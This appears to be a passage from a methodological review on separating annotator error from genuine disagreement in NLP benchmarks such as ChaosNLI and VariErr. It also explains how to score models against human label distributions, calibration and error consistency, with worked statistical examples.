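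The second panel's answers also show that noisy labels can't be the main reason accuracy falls across the agreement bins, if those bins use the new labels. The panel disagreed with the new labels on only six of the 200 abductive items (3%). Even if all six were in the most disputed fifth of the sample, the panel would have scored about 85% there. Most models scored 60% or lower in that bin.

### Checking for carelessness

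Control items give an estimate of how often people slip. ChaosNLI's workers got about 8% of its easy checks wrong. If everyone thought the same answer to a three-option item was right but slipped at that rate, the item's label entropy would be between 0.40 bits (all slips on one wrong answer) and 0.48 bits (slips split evenly between two). The SNLI items in ChaosNLI average 0.80 bits, so slips at this rate can't account for a typical disputed item, let alone one that splits 50–50. People may slip more often on confusing items, though, so this isn't a strict limit.

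Choosing good control items takes a large panel of annotators. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) introduced LiveNLI, a set of re-annotated MNLI items. Twelve were meant to be controls because all five original annotators had agreed on them, but the new annotators gave varying answers to these too. Nie and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their controls based on about 50 answers per item.

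The pattern of disagreement can also point to carelessness. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes annotators who labeled the sentiment of political text in Setswana, a southern African language. They confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair of labels, consistently across batches. The study attributes this to indirect criticism that can pass for a statement of fact. In some later batches, however, confusion increased across all pairs of labels, which the study attributes to scheduling and to annotators labeling mechanically. A concentrated pattern doesn't rule out carelessness, because a bored annotator who always clicks the same button would also produce one.

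If people take longer over a disputed item, they probably aren't clicking at random, but their slowness may reflect either ambiguity or difficulty. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three annotators made 2,100 decisions about whether conversations met a grading rubric, and they disagreed on 213. After adjustment for each person's usual speed, response time correlated with disagreement, but it also varied among unanimous decisions.

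Asking the same person twice can show whether a disagreement reflects settled opinions. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) reports that the annotator who supplied the reference labels for a set of images graded 232 of them in May 2025 and again in August, and changed 54% of the exact labels. But of the 161 images that received a visibility grade both times, 94% stayed within one grade and 89% stayed on the same side of a coarser split between good and poor. The scale was apparently finer than the annotator could reliably judge, which would also lower a model's accuracy on the exact grades.

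Few NLI datasets include repeated answers from the same person, but LiveNLI has some indirect evidence. Its annotators could choose several labels for one item, and they chose only one in 83% of responses. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people who each gave a definite answer, although the same person might have answered differently on another day.

### Asking people to explain and then re-judge

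Annotators' reasons can help separate mistakes from real differences in interpretation. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, took 500 random items from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI and gave them to four annotators, all of them either master's students in computational linguistics or the study's first author. The procedure had two rounds:

1. Each annotator chose one or more labels for every item and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. This produced 1,933 explanations.
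2. At least a month later, each annotator read all the explanations for an item, including their own, with no names attached. They then judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the people who chose it still accept their own explanation.

In one item, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral, because the text gives no upper limit on the price. Another chose contradiction, because 5 or 6 cents is not $5, and the fourth chose entailment. The last two later rejected their own explanations, so only the neutral label remained. Yet two of the other annotators thought the explanation for contradiction made sense.

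The annotators accepted 88.6% of their own explanations. Counting each label once per item, they had chosen 878 labels, of which 129 (15%) were errors. Removing the errors lowered the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. If every item kept at least one label, this eliminated about a third of the labels beyond the first on each item. Carelessness can't easily explain the remaining two-thirds, because the people who chose them still stood by their reasons after reading everyone else's.

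Removing the explanations that annotators rejected raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted raised it to 0.69. Much of this second increase is automatic, because the filter removes answers that other people reject. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report errors on 188 of the 500 items. They must be defining errors more loosely there, because 129 erroneous labels can't cover 188 items.

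The test misses any mistake that an annotator still thinks is correct. It can also count a reasonable reading as an error if the annotator changed their mind after seeing the other explanations. People who agree on a label may still disagree about what the sentences mean. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that in about 13% of LiveNLI, people gave the same label for different reasons.

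VariErr also shows that unpopular labels are more likely than average to be errors, but most are not. Among the 100 labels with the least support from ChaosNLI's crowd, 35 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random hundred. Rankings based on the other annotators' judgments did better, with up to 47 errors in the top hundred. Weber-Genzel and colleagues conclude that a few trained annotators can detect errors more reliably than a large crowd, but the comparison favors the small group because the same four people also determined what counted as an error.

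The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours. To reduce this work, *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models to write and judge the explanations. Three of the four models produced explanations for all three labels on every item, which left much more to filter in the second step. Removing model-detected errors from the training data improved a fine-tuned model more than removing human-detected errors. But using models this way is risky when the aim is to compare people with models, because a model's judgments would then determine which human answers count.

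### Is it the items or the people?

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the VariErr data to estimate how much each source of variation contributes. They model annotator i's tendency to label item j correctly on occasion t as

Y*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ,

where μⱼ stands for the true label, βⱼ for the item's difficulty, ρᵢ for the annotator's lasting habits and σᵢⱼₜ for temporary conditions such as fatigue. A link function converts the total into a probability. To allow for several valid readings, they replace μⱼ with μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is how far annotator i's own interpretation of the item departs from the shared one.

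The results depend on what counts as an error. When Chew and colleagues defined it as a departure from the consensus label, items varied more than annotators, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's log-odds scale. When they defined it as an annotator later rejecting their own explanation, annotators varied far more than items (1.19 and 0.05).

A third model covered all 7,710 usable judgments of whether an explanation made sense. Judgments varied more between judges (variance 1.16) than between items (0.94). Pairs of people who accepted each other's explanations unusually often or rarely added 0.23, and differences between the explanations' writers added only 0.02. Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit individual interpretations better than a single shared truth.

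The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The formal criterion for individual truths requires the variances for writers and for pairs to be much larger than the variance for items, but here both are much smaller. The large variance between judges means some were stricter than others, which could happen even if every item had one right answer. The estimate of that variance is also imprecise because it is based on only four judges. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) finds that the same four people used the labels in different proportions, but this could also come from either bias or interpretation.

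We can't learn much about fatigue from the data either, because the two "trials" in the consensus model are two ways of scoring the same annotation, not two separate answers. Chew and colleagues also find that the odds of departing from the consensus are nine times higher on ambiguous items. But they define an item as ambiguous when annotators judged more than one label valid, so this is close to restating that people disagreed. Properties of the text, such as sentence length and shared words, predicted almost nothing.

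### Hard items with one right answer

Losing track of the logic seems to explain little of why people disagree. If it were the main cause, sentences with words like "no," "every" and "most" should divide people more. "No dogs bark," for example, implies that no puppies bark but not that no animals bark, and a hurried reader could easily get this backward. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* tested this on ChaosNLI's 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items. Logical features of this kind explained only a few percent of the variation in entropy and couldn't identify the most disputed items. The effect might be larger in ordinary NLI data, because ChaosNLI contains mostly disputed items. The tagging software was also wrong about roughly one in nine of the sentences it marked as containing such a word.

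Items can be hard for reasons other than logic. In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026), the accuracy of people's answers varied most on questions that required an understanding of biomedical mechanisms. Those questions also showed the largest differences between people with more and less education. We would expect this pattern if the questions were hard but had right answers, because education should matter less when both readings of a question are fair. Checking whether experts agree on these questions would be a more direct test.

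Disputed items may be hard for models for a different reason than they are for people. In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) trained models to recognize offensive or hateful posts, using only one combined label for each post. The less the annotators had agreed on a post, the less confident the model was in its label (correlations of 0.37 to 0.45 across three datasets). Anand and colleagues argue that combining the labels is part of the problem, because it discards the minority's answers. A model that learned from each person's answers was more confident in some of those minority answers, but its confidence still fell with disagreement (correlations of 0.44 to 0.51). Madaan and colleagues also found falling accuracy in language models with no special training on majority labels, so this kind of training can't be the whole explanation.

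### Finding faulty items from models' answers

Asking hundreds of people about every item is expensive, so it helps to know which items to check first. Fixing faulty items can change rankings a great deal when models score close together. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) report in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second place after an earlier team removed or corrected faulty questions in GSM8K.

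Truong and colleagues look for suspicious items using only a table of which models got which items right. They start from the usual practice of summarizing a model by its average score. If that average captures everything the items reveal about a model's ability, then all the items must measure a single ability, and the data should follow what psychologists call the Rasch model:

P(model i gets item j right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − zⱼ)),

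where θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the item's difficulty. More able models are then more likely to get every item right, which is why an item's discrimination should be positive. The method flags items that correlate negatively with the rest for a person to check.

In AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, one prompt written in slang asks for a scheming character who is a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur." Models that took "bird" literally scored better than those that understood it to mean a woman. In a GSM8K question about the cost of popsicles and ice cream, the automatic grader accepted "$7" but marked "$7.00" as wrong. A human panel that only answered the questions wouldn't have found this error, because the gold label was correct.

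For each of nine benchmarks, people with relevant knowledge reviewed the 50 most suspicious items. In the best case, 42 of the 50 (84%) had a real fault, such as ambiguous wording, a wrong gold label or faulty grading. This precision is hard to judge without knowing how common faults are in a random sample. In the earlier revision of GSM8K, 88 of 997 questions (about 9%) were judged invalid. But Truong and colleagues, who also counted grading problems, found that about 30% of the first 100 questions were invalid.

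Assuming that all items measure a single ability causes both false alarms and misses. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that a good item can correlate negatively with the others if it requires a different skill. But if stronger models are better at reproducing a wrong gold label, perhaps because they have memorized it, the correlation will be positive and the item will look sound. If every model misses an item, the correlation can't be calculated because the models' scores on that item don't vary.

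The method also needs many different models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organizations, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes.

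## How should a model be scored when people disagree?

How a model should be scored depends on what the task asks for. If 30 people in 100 get a long multiplication wrong, an evaluator should still check the model's answer against the correct product. If a platform asks annotators to apply its written rules on hate speech, disagreement usually means that somebody misread a rule or that the rules don't cover the case. But if the question is whether people find a post offensive, and 30 in 100 don't, a correct answer has to include those 30.

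*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) draws on a distinction from Röttger and colleagues (2022). In *prescriptive* annotation, annotators are asked to apply one shared belief, while in *descriptive* annotation they are encouraged to report their own. The two differ in their instructions, so the same post could appear in both kinds of dataset.

Everyday inference is harder to classify. Nie and colleagues count NLI and commonsense reasoning as descriptive, because what a sentence means to someone depends on context and background knowledge. But they gave ChaosNLI's annotators exam-like instructions, asking them to decide whether a statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, and warning them that an automatic detector would estimate their accuracy and might disqualify them. Some annotators probably gave the answer they thought the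 researchers wanted, so the human label distribution probably mixes people's own judgments with guesses about the gold label.

### The case for one answer and the case for many

Most uses of human answers need one target per item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) argue in *ALTRA-TEST* that when people's answers are used to train or evaluate models, the signal annotators share matters and individual variation around it does not. Reducing people's answers to one can also keep individual mistakes out of the target.

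The main evidence on the other side is that disagreement persists when many people answer carefully. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 people judge inference items on a graded scale instead of in three categories. Nie and colleagues summarize the study as showing that the disagreements were reproducible. Plank (2022) introduced the term *human label variation* for legitimate disagreement, as opposed to a misclick or a misread instruction, and urged researchers to treat it as information.

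Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) go further in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, arguing that datasets should preserve variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German) because it embodies the plurality of human values, whether or not it improves a model. They are mainly concerned with preference data, the human choices between model outputs that developers use to train assistants. They cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found disagreement in more than 30% of examples in two such datasets and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure annotation error.

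One objection is that many decisions can only go one way. Xu and colleagues accept this and give the example of a court, which has to issue one ruling but can publish the dissenting opinions with it. That is a good answer for preferences and offensiveness, where the minority has a stake in the outcome. It is less convincing for the item about the woman with headphones, where the seven people who chose entailment may have made a mistake. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that separating variation from error is still a practical problem. Even if variation is worth preserving for its own sake, a model that reproduces it isn't necessarily better at inference.

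### Scores that use one answer per item

*Majority accuracy* is accuracy calculated with the most popular human answer in place of the gold label. It suits tasks that need a single answer, but it treats a narrow majority like a unanimous one. In one abductive item in ChaosNLI, Sadie goes on a long hike and pushes herself to reach the peak. Of 100 people, 58 thought the better explanation was that she almost gave up midway, and 42 that she wanted to go to the top. A model gets full credit for the first answer and none for the second. On another item, about Uncle Jock, who becomes rich and then poor again, people split 52–48. The standard error is five percentage points, so asking another hundred people could easily reverse the majority.

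Majority accuracy also makes it easy for a model to outscore an individual person. If 70% of people choose the same answer on every item, the average person scores 70%, and a model that always picks the majority answer scores 100%.

*Dropping disputed items* means calculating accuracy only on items where agreement passes some threshold. This makes sense when disagreement means that an item is broken, but much less sense when the benchmark is about something people naturally see differently. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses GoEmotions, a set of 58,011 Reddit comments that people labeled with 27 emotions or "neutral". All the annotators chose the same emotion on only 13.6% of the comments, so a filter that required full agreement would remove most of the benchmark.

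The items that remain may also be easy for the wrong reason. Ruiz and colleagues looked at how people and models explained their answers about TikTok posts. They suspect that success on the high-agreement questions came partly from explicit text, such as hashtags, rather than from understanding the video. This would be an example of Messick's construct-irrelevant easiness, and it would help people and models alike.

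*Agreement with a held-out person* compares the model with an individual instead of with a perfect score. If pₖ is the share of people who choose answer k, a model that gives answer k agrees with a randomly chosen person with probability pₖ, and two random people agree with each other with probability Σ pₖ². On items that split 70–30, this is 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, so a model that agrees with people 60% of the time on such items does so about as often as another person would.

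In 2025, Calderon and colleagues built a statistical test on this idea, called the Alternative Annotator Test. It holds out each annotator in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining annotators at least about as well as the held-out person does. The test requires the same people to answer every item, and 11 of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues examined don't meet that requirement.

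Scoring a model by its agreement with individuals rewards it for always giving the majority answer. On the 70–30 item, a model that does this agrees with a random person 70% of the time, while a model that gives each answer as often as people do agrees only 58% of the time, the same rate as two random people. A high score therefore can't show that a model represents the disagreement among people.

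### Measuring the distance between distributions

To test that, an evaluator compares the human label distribution p with a distribution q from the model. This can be the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, or the shares of its answers over repeated runs. One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ).

KL divergence has no upper limit. If people split 50–50 on an item and the model assigns probabilities of 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51, but if the model assigns 99.9% and 0.1%, it is 2.76. A few overconfident predictions can therefore dominate an average.

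The *Jensen–Shannon distance* compares both distributions with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2:

JS distance = √[½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)].

For people at 50–50 and a model at 90–10, the midpoint is 70–30. Then

KL(p‖m) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087,

KL(q‖m) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116.

Their average is 0.102, and its square root, the distance, is about 0.32 with natural logarithms or 0.38 with base 2. Some papers leave out the square root and report the *divergence*, which would be 0.10 with natural logarithms or 0.15 with base 2. Readers need to know which version a study used, because the same mismatch can produce any of these four numbers.

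Ranking models by distance can reverse their order under agreement. On the 70–30 item, the model that always gives the popular answer has a distance of 0.34 from people, and the model that answers in the same proportions as people has a distance of zero. The first is a better substitute for one annotator, but the second would better predict how divided a population will be.

A small distance isn't always desirable, either. Suppose an item has an obvious right answer but 8 people in 100 get it wrong, which is about the error rate on ChaosNLI's easy checks. A model that is certain of the right answer has a distance of 0.17 from the answers of all 100 people. If the benchmark is meant to measure reasoning, scoring by distance penalizes the model for avoiding their mistakes.

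### How close models come to the human spread

Nie and colleagues calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance for all nine of their models and for the second human panel. The "equal probabilities" row shows the distance a model would get if it gave every option the same probability on every item.

| | Abductive NLI | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Best of nine models | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
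| Second human panel | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Nie and colleagues don't give the base of the logarithm, but their figures for equal probabilities fit only natural logarithms. With natural logarithms, the largest possible distance is 0.83.

The human panels are about as close as random sampling allows. If two groups of 100 people come from the same population, chance alone should put them about 0.04 apart with two options and 0.06 apart with three. So the distance in the human row is mostly sampling noise, and the overall split of answers in ChaosNLI is very stable from one large group to another.

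The models are much further from the human answers. On the MNLI part, none of them did better than assigning equal probability to every label, and their typical distance is about that between a 50–50 split and a 90–10 split. BERT-base came closest there, despite having the second-lowest accuracy under the original labels. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, had the lowest accuracy on both SNLI and MNLI but also the lowest KL divergence. Presumably its predictions were less confident, so it avoided the large penalties for confident errors. A model can thus get a low divergence by making less confident predictions in general, as well as by predicting where people disagree.

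Nie and colleagues found that larger models weren't reliably closer to people. Madaan and colleagues tested six later Llama and Mistral models and report that the larger ones came closer to people than the smaller ones, and that all six came closer than giving every answer equal probability did. The distance also fell steadily while they trained two new models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. All the models were still much further from people than the two human panels were from each other. These were base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

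That further training, called instruction tuning, may make the spread of a model's answers less like the spread of people's. Ruiz and colleagues ran instruction-tuned models five times on each TikTok post. They used the *Brier score*, here the squared gap between the share of runs and the share of people saying yes. A model that always answered 50% could never score worse than 0.25, because the gap could never exceed 0.5. Yet the largest Gemma model scored 0.31 on whether posts were intolerant and 0.37 on whether they were meant to entertain. They suggest that instruction tuning makes models more confident and their answers less varied between runs, but they didn't test base models, so this is a guess.

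In 2026, Inoshita and colleagues compared four models with people on 2,000 GoEmotions comments, collecting 40 answers per comment from each model. They used base-2 divergence without the square root, so their figures aren't comparable with the table above. The divergence was 0.45 for Qwen3-8B, 0.56 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.58 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.59 for Claude Haiku 4.5. RoBERTa-base, a much older and smaller model, had a divergence of 0.30 after training on GoEmotions.

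Each of these scores is partly noise, because each comment had only three to five annotators. If a population were split evenly among three emotions and three people from it each chose one, a model that predicted the exact population shares would still have an average divergence of about 0.19.

The four models often chose different emotions from people, although the study's title suggests that models get the emotion right but miss the uncertainty. Even on comments where all annotators agreed, and there was no human disagreement to miss, the models had average divergences of 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. Three of the models overused "disapproval" and underused "neutral". Correcting the models' outputs afterward reduced the divergence by 14% at most. The outputs did carry a weak signal about human uncertainty. Their entropy correlated with human entropy at 0.20 to 0.24, compared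 with 0.47 for RoBERTa.

Models may do better when asked about the disagreement directly. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave models 120 online comments and asked what percentage of a group, such as women, would find each one toxic. They compared the estimates with the average of at least 50 ratings from members of that group. A single estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average rating from three to five women. When a question has only yes or no answers, this percentage gives the full distribution of human labels.

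This is a real ability, but matching three to five people is a modest standard. If 70% of a group would call a comment toxic, the share among three to five members typically differs from 70% by 20 to 26 percentage points. Amin and colleagues also found that switching on a model's reasoning mode could make its estimates worse. They think a model that reasons at length drifts from estimating what people would say (the descriptive task above) to applying a definition of toxicity (the prescriptive one).

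### What a model's probabilities stand for

Suppose a model gives entailment and neutral 50% each. Those probabilities might be a prediction that people will split evenly, or they might reflect uncertainty about which answer is right. Baan and colleagues point out that researchers read the same probabilities both ways, often without saying which they mean. The two readings call for opposite behavior on an item that the model interprets correctly but people dispute. A 50–50 split would be correct as a forecast of human answers but misleading as a warning that the model may be wrong.

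Ordinary training doesn't settle the matter, because most datasets record one label per item, and training on them doesn't specifically teach a model to represent uncertainty about its own correctness. Baan and colleagues recommend using the model's probabilities to represent human variation and estimating the risk of error separately, for example with a second model that predicts when the first will fail. They concede that it can still be useful to test a model for something it wasn't designed to do.

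The confusion matters most for *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Evaluators usually sort predictions into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (nᵦ/N) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|,

where bin b contains nᵦ of the N predictions. If a model is 90% confident on 100 items, it should get 90 of them right.

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that measuring calibration against the majority answer can penalize a model that predicts the human label distribution perfectly. If people split 75–25 on every item, such a model would be 75% confident in the popular answer each time. An evaluator who counts the majority answer as correct would find the model right 100% of the time and record a calibration error of 0.25. To reduce that error to zero, the model would have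 to assign 100% confidence to the majority answer, as if everybody agreed.

On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, the perfect predictor has an error of 0.25, while RoBERTa, which predicts human opinion far less well, has an error of 0.14. *Temperature scaling*, which sharpens or flattens all of a model's probabilities by the same factor, cuts RoBERTa's error to 0.03. By this measure, RoBERTa is then close to ideal and the perfect predictor is badly miscalibrated.

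Baan and colleagues propose comparing the distributions item by item with the *total variation distance*, ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|, which is 0.4 for the 50–50 and 90–10 example. The perfect predictor then scores zero. RoBERTa scores 0.26, and temperature scaling lowers this only to 0.22. Scaling reduces the number of items on which the model is far off, but also the number on which it is almost exactly right. Baan and colleagues also built two stand-ins for a very good model, each from 20 of the 100 human answers to an item. The two stand-ins' errors were distributed almost identically, while RoBERTa made many much larger errors, with or without scaling.

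A defender of ordinary calibration could reply that it tests something different, which is whether the model's probabilities match how often its answers agree with the majority. By that standard, 75% is a poor probability if the model always agrees with the majority. Evaluators can also measure calibration against a randomly chosen person's answer, and the perfect predictor would pass that test. But averaging over items can still hide errors. If everyone chooses entailment on half the items and people split evenly on the rest, a model that gives entailment a 75% probability every time looks calibrated, though that probability is wrong for every item. The objection is therefore strongest when an evaluator wants to know whether a model recognizes which items divide people.

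### Agreement with people and being right

If a task has a true answer, a model that disagrees with people may be right. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows how to compare people and a model when nobody has observed the true answers. The method gives an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's.

The limit on people starts from the fact that two annotators who are both right must agree. If one annotator being right never makes the other less likely to be right, they are both right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. It follows that, for K annotators,

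average true accuracy ≤ √[(1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ P(annotators i and j agree)],

where the sum includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. For SNLI's five annotators, this gives 90.4%. Leaving out the self-pairs gives a tighter approximation of 87.9%.

The lower limit on the model's accuracy is its agreement with the majority label. This agreement can't exceed the model's true accuracy if, when the majority label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the true answer as to repeat the wrong one. SemBERT, a 2020 model, matched 91.9% of SNLI's labels. That is above the human figure of 90.4%, so Xu and colleagues certify it as better than the average annotator, with a confidence of over 99.9%. On a five-way sentiment task, the best model reached 59.1%, below even the tighter human figure of 66.0%.

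The condition on the model is the weak point. If ten of 100 items have wrong labels and a model has learned to reproduce every label, it agrees with the labels 100% of the time but is right only 90% of the time, so the supposed lower limit is ten percentage points too high. A model trained on human labels could easily pick up human mistakes this way, as RoBERTa-large may have done on MNLI.

Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions by asking ten people and two models for the most common color or shape in 100 generated images, for which the true answers were known. The assumptions held. But the models presumably learned from the exact contents of generated images, not from people's answers, so they had little chance to pick up human errors. Xu and colleagues advise collecting a small set of true labels before relying on the method, but it isn't clear that a true label exists for an SNLI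 item on which people split evenly.

### When a model can stand in for an annotator

Omar and colleagues ask whether adding a model to a human panel lowers agreement. Their test works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and three human answers for each.
2. Replace one of the three answers with the model's.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panel and for the mixed one.
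4. Repeat many times. The model passes if, in at least about 95% of the repetitions, the mixed panel's alpha stays within a set margin of the human one.

The margin is 0.1 × (1 − alpha), where alpha is the agreement among annotators, so it is wider when they agree less. The test does not use the annotators' identities, so different people can answer different items.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with one standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. Results depended heavily on the dataset. On a dataset about loneliness, human alpha was 0.90, but no model passed, and the best mixed panel under the standard prompt reached only 0.61. On ChaosNLI, human alpha was 0.28 and the mixed panels ranged from 0.23 to 0.32.

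One dataset of photographs, CIFAR-10H, has independent gold labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether more accurate models were more likely to pass. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but people were right 94% of the time on those photographs, so agreement is a much better guide to truth there than on disputed items.

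Passing the test means little when people barely agree. In a panel of three, a random answer affects two of the three pairs, which removes roughly two-thirds of the agreement. If human alpha is 0.1, the loss is about 0.07, which is within the margin of 0.09, so random answers can pass, but at 0.2 the loss is about 0.13, which exceeds the margin of 0.08. In simulations, a random model never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when it is 0.2 or higher.

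A model can also pass without reproducing the spread of human answers. In 49 of the 71 passes with the standard prompt, the mixed panel agreed more than the human one, as expected from a model that tends to give popular answers. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test that fails a model for raising agreement too much, and another that tests each group of annotators separately. On DICES-350, a set of conversations that people rated for safety, four models passed against the whole pool of annotators. Only one, Gemma-3-12B, also passed in all 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

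None of these versions can detect a mistake that the model shares with the people it replaces. If both give the same wrong answers, replacing a person with the model does not lower agreement.

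## How do you measure whether a model and people fail on the same items?

If a benchmark's gold labels are reliable, an evaluator can check whether a model and a person get the same items wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency, which measures this overlap and corrects for the errors that two answerers share by chance. It uses Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 that usually measures how much two annotators' answers agree, but applies it to whether each answer is right or wrong.

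Suppose a person and a model answer the same 100 items. Each gets 80 right, and they have ten errors in common.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The *observed overlap* is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong, here (70 + 10)/100 = 0.80. The *expected overlap* is what chance would produce if their errors were unrelated. With accuracies a and b,

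expected overlap = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Kappa is the part of the possible overlap beyond chance that actually occurred:

κ = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

Counting shared errors gives the same result. Chance would produce four and complete overlap would produce 20, so ten shared errors is 6/16 of the way from chance to complete overlap.

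Kappa is 1 when two answerers are right and wrong on exactly the same items, 0 when they overlap as much as expected by chance, and negative when they overlap less. In the earlier ten-item example, where everyone scored 70%, the person has a kappa of 1 with Model A and −0.43 with Model B.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that making similar errors is necessary but not sufficient for two systems to be using the same strategy. For example, the sorting algorithms Quicksort and Mergesort always put a list in the same order, but they use different steps.

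Faulty gold labels can also produce shared errors, as on the item about the woman with headphones. If all ten shared errors in the table came from faulty labels, removing those items would leave the person and the model with ten errors each on the remaining 90, none of them shared, and kappa would drop from 0.375 to −0.125. An evaluator should check the labels of the items both got wrong before drawing conclusions from kappa.

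### Why accuracy still matters

Now suppose the model gets 95 of the 100 items right, and its five errors are all on items that the person also misses. The observed overlap is 0.85 and the expected overlap is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77, so

κ = (0.85 − 0.77)/(1 − 0.77) ≈ 0.35.

This kappa is lower than in the first example, where half of the model's errors were on items the person got right. It is also the highest the model could have. Geirhos and colleagues show that the observed overlap can't exceed 1 − |a − b| or fall below |a + b − 1|. For a person who scores 80%, these limits give the following range.

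| Model accuracy | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible kappa | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Lowest possible kappa | −0.36 | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0 |

If the model makes no errors and the person makes some, the observed and expected overlap are equal, so kappa is zero however many errors the person makes. If neither makes an error, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

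So a model that improves by fixing its errors can appear less human, even if people also make every error it still makes. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that kappa still depends on accuracy, even though it corrects for it. Safak (2020) proposed rescaling kappa between its limits, which would give the 95% model a score of 1. But that score would rest on five items, and if the person had got one of them right and missed another item instead, it would drop to 0.75.

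### Kappa as a share of copied answers

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain kappa in everyday terms in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. They imagine that the model copies the person's result, right or wrong, on some share of the items and answers the rest independently. If the two are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of copied results, so a kappa of 0.375 would mean that the model copied the person's result on 37.5% of the items.

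In the first example, a model that copied the person's answers 37.5% of the time would copy 7.5 of the person's 20 errors. It would answer the other 12.5 items independently and miss 20% of them, or 2.5, by chance. That makes ten shared errors, as in the table. Real models don't copy from the people in the experiment, but imagining that they do makes a unitless number easier to interpret.

If the accuracies differ, kappa is the copied share multiplied by a correction factor. With a as the person's accuracy, the factor for right and wrong answers is

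f = 2a(1 − a)/(1 − expected overlap).

For the person at 80% and the model at 95%, f is 0.32/0.23 ≈ 1.39, so the maximum kappa of 0.35 corresponds to a copied share of 25%. A model that copied a quarter of the person's results and got everything else right would make five errors per hundred items, all on items the person also got wrong.

The factor depends on who is assumed to be copying. If the person copied from the model, the same kappa would correspond to the person copying 84% of the items and getting all the rest wrong. Both percentages are equally correct, so a report that uses this interpretation should specify who copies from whom.

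The factor is 1 if the person gets exactly half of the items right, whatever the model's accuracy. Klein and colleagues recommend, in theory, choosing items that people get right half the time, because kappa then equals the copied share. This makes kappa easier to interpret but doesn't remove its upper limit. A model that is 95% accurate could have copied at most 10% of such a person's results, because copying more would give it more than five errors per hundred items.

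A human accuracy of 50% is also a poor target for items with two options, because people could reach it by guessing. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that people's errors on distorted photographs overlapped much less once the distortion reduced accuracy to chance level. On clear photographs there were few errors to compare. Klein and colleagues suggest aiming for a human accuracy of about 75%, and no more than 90%, which also helps to keep participants motivated. Human accuracy was close to that target for Arthur's participants on Abductive NLI, but near the upper limit for SNLI's annotators.

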